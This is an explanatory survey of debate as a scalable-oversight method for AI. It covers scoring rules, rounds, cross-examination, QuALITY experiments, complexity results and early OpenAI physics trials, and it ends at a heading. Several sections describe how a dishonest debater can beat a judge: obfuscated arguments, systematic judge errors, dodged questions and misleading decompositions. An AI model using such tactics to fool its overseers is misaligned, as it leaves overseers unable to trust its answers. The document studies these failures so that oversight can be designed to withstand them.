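# Design choices in debate protocols: incentives, rounds of cross-examination, and who writes and judges

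## How a debate protocol works and what its designer must choose

A debate protocol is a set of rules under which two debaters, people or AI models, argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge who knows less about the subject than they do. The judge then picks an answer or gives each answer a probability. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the idea as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Researchers have since tried it with students, freelancers and language models, and have varied nearly every rule.

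The debate proposal addresses a problem with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Irving and colleagues point out that a person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and can at least recognise success in others, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that RLHF then teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Scalable oversight is the general problem of giving useful feedback to a system more capable than its supervisor.

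One remedy is to have a second model point out flaws in the answer. Its criticism may also be wrong in ways the person cannot see, so somebody has to criticise that too, and so on. Debate structures this series of criticisms as a game.

### The game and its central bet

In the simplest version, play runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
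3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. Nobody has listed everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters chose their strongest reply at every fork, the end of that path is evidence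 about the whole tree, and the judge only has to assess the last step. (An analogy with complexity theory suggests that a weak judge could settle very hard questions this way, given perfect play.)

None of the five steps refers to truth, so the protocol links winning to being right only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that claim holds, an opponent can expose a debater's lie, and honesty becomes the best strategy for both. Otherwise, the same game trains debaters to lie skillfully. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could be true in one setting and false in another. Designers spend much of their effort trying to make it true.

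### One debate from start to finish

Michael and colleagues include the transcript of a short debate between two people about "The Cool War", a science-fiction story of duelling spies. They chose it because the debate went well, so it illustrates the rules but is not evidence that they work. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to the Cubans. Debater A must argue that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and debater B that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot and starts by giving each answer a 50 per cent probability.

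The judge receives both opening arguments at the same time. A quotes a report that two Cuban agents have been arrested with a cache of arms, and that they claim a "fat little Russian" framed them. B quotes what Pashkov told the Cubans at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." That sounds like a confession of motive, and the judge moves to 70 per cent for B. The judge also complains that A's evidence never mentioned arms, although it did. The judge then asks A whether the fat little Russian is Pashkov, and asks B for the full passage around the sale.

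In the second round A quotes a line in which Pashkov gives his hospital-gown size as short and fat, and objects that B has shown little more than a sale. B quotes more friendly talk between Pashkov and his customers. The judge admits the earlier misreading, shifts to 60 per cent for A, and asks how the framing worked. A settles the matter in the third round by pointing out that B's conversation took place before the arrests, and that in between Pashkov took the invoice he had stolen from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car. B spends the turn quoting the sale at greater length, including the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, which helps A. The judge notes that all of A's evidence comes later in the story than B's and that B has contested none of it, and ends the debate at 99 per cent for A, the correct answer.

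### What the designer has to settle

A protocol's designer must choose how to score the debaters and the judge. Michael and colleagues scored a debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, so A scored about −0.01 and B about −6.6. They scored the judge by log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that judges get the best expected score by reporting honestly. A judge who is 70 per cent sure can expect −0.88, before the penalty for length, by reporting 70 per cent, but −2.0 by reporting 99. The scores went onto a leaderboard, while judges were paid by the hour. In the original game, a debater either wins or loses. Irving and colleagues worry that this gives a debater who is behind a reason to gamble, perhaps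 on something misleading, and they suggest graded scores as a possible remedy.

In this protocol, the judge decided the number of rounds, so neither debater could count on having the last word. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fixed the number at three in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used only opening arguments, with no replies, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added one round of written counter-arguments. An extra round gives an honest debater a chance to expose a lie, but it also takes more time to read and gives a dishonest debater another chance to confuse the issue.

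The designer must also choose who may ask questions. In "The Cool War" the judge asked questions between rounds, and everyone could see them. In cross-examination, one debater questions the other and can then quote the answers to the judge. With cross-examination, A could have asked B whether the sale came before the arrests, and B would have had to concede the point or tell a lie that a quotation could expose.

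The experimenters also told A and B which answers to defend. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, so that the game would not reward anyone for defending an answer they believed false. In their own experiments, however, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest player can beat any liar, a debater trained to play well would end up honest. Assigning positions guarantees that every debate has one true side and one false side, which makes it easy to measure whether the judge can tell them apart. Letting debaters choose is closer to how people would use an AI system. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), one model proposes an answer and another decides whether to agree with it or attack it.

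The designer's last choice is whom to recruit. "Expert" can mean either someone who knows the subject or someone skilled at the task. In this debate, knowing the subject means having read the story. The debaters had read it and the judge had not, which makes the judge a lay judge. Skill at judging means noticing things such as that A's evidence comes later than B's, or that B has left it unanswered. The judge overlooked the arms in A's first quotation through inattention, and knowing more about spies would not have prevented that. Irving and colleagues expect people to differ in this skill, for instance in how far they accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, and they suggest that practice or better instructions might improve it. A designer can therefore recruit for knowledge and for skill separately. Michael and colleagues did so with debaters, drawing 12 of their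 19 participants from New York University's debate team and giving the debaters the story to read. For future work, they want skilled judges with no expertise in the subject.

### Collecting arguments and training models

Researchers use debate for two different purposes, and a design that suits one can be wrong for the other. One purpose is to collect a dataset. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues paid freelancers to read long stories and argue for assigned answers, then released 2,944 arguments, half of them for wrong answers, with supporting quotations. They hoped others would use the dataset to train models that explain competing answers and cite evidence for them. Assigning positions suits this purpose well because the dataset needs good arguments for wrong answers too. Each argument also has to make sense without its author there to answer questions, and the cost per argument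 matters a good deal.

The other use is to supervise a model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes supervision during training, which aims to make honesty the model's best policy, from a check during use, which aims to catch a false answer. In training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model this way by having it debate copies of itself. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the model can state its answer without a debate.

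The rules need to be much more robust when debates are used for training. A freelancer who discovers a rhetorical trick spoils a few entries in a dataset, but a model that finds the same trick during training earns reward for it and learns to repeat it. This is how judge hacking begins, in which debaters learn to win the verdict without being right. There are also too many debates for people to judge them all, so a model that predicts human verdicts has to judge most of them. A protocol that depends on a patient human asking shrewd questions may not work with that model as the judge. Some judging errors also do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues observe that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

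Expert judges are attractive for building a dataset, because a judge who knows the subject is more likely to attach the right label. But they defeat the purpose of a test of supervision, since a judge who already knows the answer does not need the debate. The two uses can still support each other. Michael and colleagues propose collecting verdicts from skilled human judges, training an AI judge on them, and then training debaters against that AI judge while people continue to correct it.

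### QuALITY and the hidden story

To find out whether a judge reached the truth, an experimenter needs questions that the judge cannot answer but somebody else can. Much of the research takes them from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long English texts. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it by hiring writers to read each text in full and write questions with four possible answers. The set has 6,737 questions on 381 texts, mostly old science-fiction stories, with an average length of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

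Each question went to two groups of readers. One group read the whole text without a time limit and confirmed that the question had a single best answer. The other had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to answer. The 3,360 questions that most of the second group got wrong make up the HARD subset, from which debate experiments usually draw. Readers with no time limit answered only 89 per cent of these correctly, so a perfect score is not a realistic target for a judge. The experimenter keeps the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assigns one to each debater.

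Hiding the story from the judge then creates an information gap. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge hardly helps, and the judge must rely on what the debaters reveal. Software marks quotations that match the text exactly, so the judge can trust the quoted words, though not necessarily the debater's interpretation of them. The judge needs some verified evidence of this kind because, as Irving and colleagues remark, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never shown. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote 250 characters per turn, so the debaters' quotations together revealed at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story per round. Parrish and colleagues made the gap much narrower in the single-turn experiment by letting judges look through the story for 90 seconds.

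The information gap is an imperfect stand-in for a gap in ability. Irving and colleagues describe it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". A judge who lacks a page of a story is in a different position from one who has every page of a proof but cannot follow it. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit reported with hidden stories comes from debaters fetching evidence rather than from any improvement in the judge's ability to check an argument. They instead use programming problems and logic puzzles, where the judge sees the whole task and the proposed answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses questions on ten scientific and technological developments that most people have never heard of, such as mirror life, so the judge's disadvantage is unfamiliarity with the topic.

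### Why accuracy needs a comparison

Suppose judges pick the right answer in four debates out of five, when guessing would give them one in two. That result alone doesn't show that the debates helped, because the judges also saw passages from a story that was otherwise hidden from them. They might have done as well with those passages and no argument, or with one adviser and no opponent.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions but hears from no opponent. In Michael and colleagues' version, the consultant has a 50 per cent chance of being assigned the wrong answer, and gets twice the space so that the judge sees as much text per round as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert faces one person who cannot check the expert's claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation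 as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept an answer from a single model.

Michael and colleagues also ran the question about Pashkov as a consultancy, with the consultant assigned the wrong answer. Over eleven turns the judge asked for more quotations, a plot summary, and the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant supplied much of this and mentioned the arrests when pressed, but never mentioned the invoice planted in the stolen car. The judge suspected that something was missing but gave up, assigning the wrong answer a 60 per cent probability. In a debate, it would have been the opponent's job to produce the invoice.

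Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that when debate beats consultancy, this may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore add a condition in which the judge answers without help and another in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. But if today's models mostly choose the correct answer, a judge in the second condition who believes everything they say will score very well without exercising any oversight.

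Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the incentive to be honest instead. They run the protocol once with a model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, then subtract the log of the probability the judge gives the false answer from the log of the probability it gives the true one. If the judge gives the honest model's answer a probability of 0.8 and the lying model's answer 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 in natural logarithms. A positive difference means the model does better by being honest. The measure works for protocols with or without an opponent, but it depends on how closely a model told to lie resembles one that would lie unprompted.

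## What theory says about rewards and the number of rounds

Theorists treat a debate as a game and ask what would happen if both debaters played as well as possible. Their conclusions about honesty all depend on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim is true, it takes only a few lines to show that a winner-takes-all reward favours honesty.

### Why a winner-takes-all reward should favour honesty

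Suppose that two debaters are equally able and have equal chances to speak, so that two copies of the same strategy each win half the time, and that some honest strategy beats every dishonest one more often than not, because every lie has a reply that will convince the judge. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither debater can gain by switching while the other keeps the same strategy. A strategy that usually loses to some rival strategy cannot be part of an equilibrium, because the opponent would switch to the rival, and the loser could then get back to winning half the time by copying it. Dishonest strategies usually lose to the honest one, so neither debater lies at equilibrium.

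The argument works only if the two debaters' rewards are opposed. Irving and colleagues considered giving both debaters an extra reward when both are honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base that reward, so the debaters could earn it by telling lies that are consistent with each other. Graded scores avoid this problem as long as Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

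Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* (2020) that a plain win or loss also works badly when debaters state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. An honest debater says 98 per cent and a dishonest one says 99.99. If the verdict goes to whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. They therefore switched to a proper scoring rule and trained for expected score. Under a logarithmic rule, for example, the honest debater's expected score is −0.098 and the dishonest debater's is −0.184, because the dishonest debater loses many more points in the rare case that the claim is false.

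Even with the right rewards, the equilibrium argument assumes that the debaters are evenly matched and that training reaches the equilibrium and stays there. A much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, but running the same model on both sides avoids this problem. Irving and colleagues describe how training might leave the equilibrium. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Real training will in any case stop short of perfect play, and they admit that their hope for honesty near perfect play is "far from a solid argument".

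The judge has to be good enough that a debater whose lie is exposed loses. This includes accepting that one proven flaw defeats an argument, however persuasive the rest of it sounds. That rule is unusual, since in ordinary competitive debating a speaker who ignores most of the other side's points loses marks.

Irving and colleagues tried the game in a toy setting where a computer could search for nearly perfect play. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. One program argued for the right label and the other for a wrong one. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters picked the pixels and the liar had to name its false label at the start, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images. This advantage depended heavily on the liar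 having to commit. When the liar could wait, and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, the honest debater won on 74.4 per cent. Going second also helped a debater, though much less when the liar had to commit.

### What more rounds buy

Irving and colleagues analyze what extra rounds add by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters may have unlimited computing power. The range of questions this judge can settle depends on how many statements the debaters make.

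| Statements | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions it can answer unaided | P |
| One | Questions whose answer it can check once somebody supplies the evidence | NP |
| Two | Whether some opening argument survives every possible reply | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number, *n* | The same, with *n* alternating arguments and replies | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | Anything a computer can work out in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

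The rows with a fixed number of statements correspond to levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Most complexity theorists expect each level to contain questions that the level below doesn't, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, any fixed number of rounds limits which questions a protocol can decide, and adding a round lets it decide more.

Even a debate of two statements can draw out the best answer. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, Alice has to open with the best one in the world, because otherwise Bob will name a better one. This works only if Bob hears her answer before giving his. Debates lose this advantage when the debaters write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, as in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn format.

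A dispute about a computation is a simple example of the power of a long debate. Alice claims to know the state of a program after a billion steps, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can check one step but not a billion. So Alice must say what state the program was in after 500 million steps, and Bob must say which half contains an error. If he picks the second half, Alice gives the state after 750 million steps and Bob chooses again. The disputed stretch shrinks to about 977,000 steps after ten rounds and about 950 after twenty. After thirty rounds, a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

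Alice's final state is false, and she cannot hide that by lying about a midpoint. Everybody agrees on the starting state, so if her midpoint is false, the first half leads from a true state to a false one, and if her midpoint is true, the second half does. Bob can therefore always choose a stretch that starts true and ends false, and once that stretch is one step long, the judge will see the mistake. If all of Alice's states had been true, there would be no such stretch for Bob to choose. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round.

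The same trick can count the primes below some enormous number. Alice gives the total for the whole range and for half of it, Bob names the half she has miscounted, and the judge ends up doing some addition and testing one number. A game of Go fits the model even more directly, since two players can "debate" who is winning by playing on until a novice can count the score. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that few problems come in the form of a two-player zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues likewise call the link to PSPACE an analogy, and do not expect machine learning to reach all of it. (With cross-examination the ceiling rises further still, to a class called NEXP, if the debaters again have unlimited computing power.)

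Halving also fails when the computation involves chance. Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely improbable, which leaves Bob with no single bad step to point to.

The more serious problem is that Bob has to know which half is wrong, which requires knowing the true state after 500 million steps. A debater with unlimited computing power can always compute it, but a real one may be sure that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing where her argument goes wrong.

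### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano show how a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but it has so many steps, and so few bad ones, that neither can find the flaw.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. The question is whether it has any. The honest debater says yes, because a certain test reports that the number is composite, and backs this with a short proof that the test is always right: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test works. The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X, and makes two claims of its own: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and none above X. (The example works best if the search stops at the square root, below which RSA-2048 has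 exactly one prime factor. Then exactly one of the two claims is false.)

The dishonest debater picks X so that the factor is about equally likely to lie on either side. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell would be able to factor RSA-2048 by repeated halving, using about a thousand answers. So the honest debater can only protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. Both arguments are long, and any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest one and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

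Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in a short proof are easy to find while factors of huge numbers are hard to find, so failing to find a mistake is reassuring only for the proof. They worry about arguments where the honest debater has no such difference to point out, and as far as they could tell, it was possible to build one for every physics question they were studying.

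Their second example shows how to construct an obfuscated argument in pure logic. Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that, for all anyone knows, has an even chance of being true, and claims both A and "A implies F". At least one of these must be false, so she hides the problem one level further down, with two more coin-flip statements, B and C. To support A, she claims:

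1. B implies A.
2. If B implies A, then A.

To support "A implies F", she claims:

3. C implies that A implies F.
4. If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

If all four claims were true, F would follow. In fact exactly one is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| The facts | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | 1 |
| A is false, B is false | 2 |
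| A is true, C is true | 3 |
| A is true, C is false | 4 |

For instance, if A is false, then "A implies F" holds because a false statement implies anything, so claims 3 and 4 hold. If B is true, claim 1 is false because it has something true implying something false, while claim 2 holds because its condition is false. If A, B and C are each equally likely to be true or false, each of the four claims has a one-in-four chance of being the false one.

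Alice can keep splitting her claims, and after ten levels she has 1,024, one of which is false. In the billion-step computation, each round brought Bob closer to the error because he knew which part to examine next. Here he has to guess, so each extra round halves his chance of reaching the false claim, from one in four after two rounds to about one in a thousand after ten. Stopping early doesn't help him either, because the judge would then have to rule on a claim like A, which nobody can assess.

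Bob could honestly say that each claim has a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, but to reward him for that, a judge would have to tell a 99.9 per cent chance of being true from 100 per cent. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote for comparison, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to favour the right side, which they think is probably unreasonable. A judge with time to check all 1,024 claims could read both arguments in full and would not need the debate.

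This removes most of debate's theoretical power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. In MA, short for Merlin and Arthur, Merlin writes one proof of manageable length and Arthur checks it, possibly using randomness, with a small chance of error. MA is little more than NP with randomness, and one debater writing one proof is enough to establish any conclusion in it. A reader suggested under their post that each debater should write out a complete argument in advance for the other to attack. This works, but only for arguments short enough to write out, so it is also limited to MA.

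The loss matters in practice because experts often know things that they cannot prove to a lay person step by step. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be rightly 90 per cent sure of an answer. Explaining why to someone without the physicist's concepts can take a very long argument, and the physicist may be no better than anyone else at finding a flaw in such an argument.

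### Repairing the guarantee

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, restrict the game so that the honest debater can always do the work it requires. They assume that both debaters have a procedure for answering the question, which may be written in ordinary language and includes some steps that need human judgment. The debaters predict what a person would say at those steps, and the protocol uses real human judgments only when necessary. If the procedure takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* steps of work, and still beats a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have modest workloads.

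In one version, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Bob can find the step by running the procedure himself and looking for the first place where Alice departs from it. Alice can't use an obfuscated argument because she has to follow the agreed procedure and may not invent a new argument. This requires a procedure that a patient person could, in principle, have checked from end to end. In their slides on the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list obfuscated arguments as a problem for the future.

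They also handle judgments that people disagree on. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and tells the debaters to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Alice drops a study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. Bob can accept this estimate or stop the debate to challenge it. If he challenges it, human raters judge whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who say it is flawed is close to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never challenges anything, Alice's answer stands. Alice is therefore rewarded for predicting human judgment accurately at every step, and Bob is rewarded for finding a step where her prediction is wrong.

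This version also assumes that small errors do not accumulate. If every human judgment shifts by at most some small amount, the chance of a given final answer must shift by at most *K* times that amount, where *K* is a modest constant. Many plans do not meet this condition. If a plan needs 1,000 judgments all to go the right way, and the chance of each doing so falls from 100 to 99.9 per cent, the plan's chance of success falls to 37 per cent. The same change would move an average of 1,000 judgments by only 0.1 percentage points.

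Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgments grows with *K*² and is otherwise constant, however long the computation. The constant is large, though. With *K* = 1, the protocol as published would ask human raters to judge the disputed step about 20 million times, because it has to estimate their rate of agreement to within 1 part in 600. A tighter analysis would probably reduce this number considerably. When human answers don't vary, a single check is enough.

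*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses obfuscation by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice can contest an estimate as too high or too low. Bob now earns reward for estimates that Alice cannot improve on, so he no longer has to find the flaw.

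In the earlier logic argument with 1,024 claims, Bob can call each claim 99.9 per cent likely. Alice knows no better than he does where the flaw lies, so she cannot show that any of his estimates is wrong. Yet her conclusion needs every claim to hold, so Bob's small doubts about each one are together enough to defeat it.

An honest proof with 1,024 indispensable steps would raise the same doubts, so the guarantee for honest provers assumes stability, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not overturn the conclusion. In the paper's example, Alice wants Bob to accept a change to some computer code. She has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob doubts that any one of them proves much. An honest prover who has a stable breakdown into solvable parts can always win. When a dishonest prover offers an unstable or obfuscated argument,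 an honest estimator wins on average, using about as much computation as the opponent. The protocol thus errs towards rejecting claims. Alice needs only one stable breakdown, and training should teach her to look for it because unstable ones lose on average. It is not known how many important truths have a stable breakdown.

### How much the judge has to read

A judge can reach the right verdict in a long debate by reading only a small part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict. They show that log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough for a computation built from *s* elementary logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, names one that he says is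 wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then looks up Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which are the other three bits.

For a billion gates, that comes to 33 bits. The halving game needed thirty rounds to narrow a billion steps to one. This game needs only two turns, but Alice's turn is a billion entries long, so a debate can use fewer rounds if its statements are longer. In both games, Bob replies after Alice has committed herself, and the judge looks only at what Bob points to.

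For any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. (The exact theorem concerns PSPACE/poly, which also gives the judge advice of polynomial length for each size of question.) If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least the logarithm of its length, and reading at random saves at most about three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate around 20 bits for a question a million bits long. That is the minimum, and their formula allows up to 43 if the computation has a trillion gates, which is still very few.

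The paper again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and leaves open whether the result holds without it. A bit is also an odd unit for human effort, since reading one takes almost no time, while judging whether a study is flawed may take an afternoon. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses a more natural unit, the yes-or-no question answered by human judgment, and aims for a protocol that asks as few of these as possible.

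### When the judge makes mistakes

If the judge rules on a single step, the outcome of the debate depends on that ruling. Random errors are a minor problem, because several people can judge the step, or the same person can judge it again. Systematic errors are much worse, because Alice can choose where in the billion-step computation to put her false step, and she needs only one place where the judge will reliably mistake it for a correct one. A judge who is correct on 99 per cent of steps could therefore decide every debate wrongly.

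In a 2025 post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute suggests a defence for cases where people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly and nobody knows which ones. Bob may overwrite the human answers to any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors up to that size.

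Measuring errors as a share of the total can understate how often people err in debates. People might be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters could steer nearly every debate towards strange questions within that 1 per cent. One reader raised the opposite worry, that because any one topic is a tiny part of everything people might ask, Bob could use his allowance to overwrite every answer that bears on it, and true claims would lose as well. It is also hard to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. The discussion under the post suggests either paying teams of experts to answer a sample of the questions more carefully, or raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly.

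Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a related argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that systematic judging errors could let dishonest debaters win, and propose diverse juries as a possible remedy. The juries must be diverse because adding jurors who share a bias leaves the bias in place.

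*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats the judge's mistakes as a known failure rate per round. A single model defends a claim, and a human judge checks one detail at a time, rejecting the claim at the first failed check and accepting it after enough passes. The number of rounds therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, a true claim passes 98 per cent of the time, and the judge wants to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones. Four checks could let through 6.25 per cent of false claims, and six could reject more than 11 per cent of true ones, so only five checks meet both targets. If the judge is tired or has to spread the same effort over more checks, there might be no number of checks that meets both.

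The calculation is only as accurate as the failure rates it uses. If an organiser checks a conference schedule against one of 100 requirements, chosen at random each time, a schedule that breaks a single requirement has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each check, and it takes about 300 checks to catch it 95 per cent of the time. But nobody can work out such a rate in advance for an argument about physics or ethics.

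Theorems can't establish how good real judges are. The PSPACE result assumes that the judge is an algorithm that never makes mistakes, and doubly-efficient debate goes further by treating human judgments as the definition of a correct answer. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge with no training in the subject ruling on one line of a proof thousands of pages long. Both debaters accept three statements about mathematical objects called functors, but Alice denies a fourth, that a certain "free functor" is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see from the form of the sentences that the fourth follows from the other three. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they also worry that a debater might slip in something that only looks logical. In theory, a judge who can follow only three statements at a time can also judge a debate involving a hundred,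 but they suspect that people would make more mistakes that way.

The theoretical results suggest a simple check, which is to ask the judge for an opinion after every statement. If the last statement still changes the verdict, the debate has not settled the question, however many rounds it had.

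## Exploratory trials with physics questions, and the invention of a cross-examination rule

The theorems assume that the judge rules correctly on the small claim at the end of a debate. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing whether real debaters and judges could reach such a ruling. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how the debates kept going wrong and how the team added rules in response.

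They explain their problem using the example of hiring a physicist. A layperson who pays the physicist according to how good the answers look gives the physicist a reason to be lazy and persuasive. A scheme that gets honest answers from the physicist might also work on an AI system that knows more physics than any person.

### Physics puzzles and a target of 90 per cent

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of the concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the melted ice fills the space the cube had displaced. One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse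 one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding.

The team also tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in quotations, but preferred physics because the judge then had to cope with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts. Good questions were hard to find because attentive judges had to get them wrong often, debaters had to get them right reliably, and no single argument could settle them. A question about slinkies failed because, although videos show clearly what a slinky does, the debaters could not find a convincing explanation of why. Other questions turned out to have a second reasonable answer, which nobody noticed until somebody tried to argue for it. Barnes and Christiano later added a "question-definer", a person with no more physics than the judge, who told the debaters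 what a question meant without seeing the debate.

### How the early debates failed

In the original plan, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged the transcripts. The team would compare these workers' accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers hurried through the task, and screening for clever ones did not solve this.

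The team then brought in better judges, who were very able and motivated and could question the debaters. These judges spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably. Haste could not be the whole explanation, so the team looked for faults in the debates themselves.

In the exploratory trials, the dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of the argument. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "density varying" meant and asked an unrelated question in return. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions had been answered. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating their most convincing point in slightly different words.

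The dishonest debater also did well by choosing a misleading way to break the problem down, so that every claim in the argument could be true and the conclusion still wrong. This seemed to work best when the honest debater could only attack. The team therefore decided that both sides should write at the same time, each building a case and criticising the other's.

By this stage the team had dropped the comparison with judges who read one explanation or none, in favour of a 90 per cent target. The target was quicker to check, and they wanted honesty to have an advantage so large that everyone taking part could feel it. This let them change the rules quickly, but it also limits what the trials can show. A dishonest debater who fools a careful judge once by dodging a question shows that the tactic exists and that the rules permit it, but not how often it works or how much a new rule reduces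 it. The team changed judges, questions and rules along the way, often played the debaters themselves, and looked for the easiest questions on which debate should have worked but didn't. Neither report gives a rate of correct verdicts.

### Screening judges for reasoning and against physics

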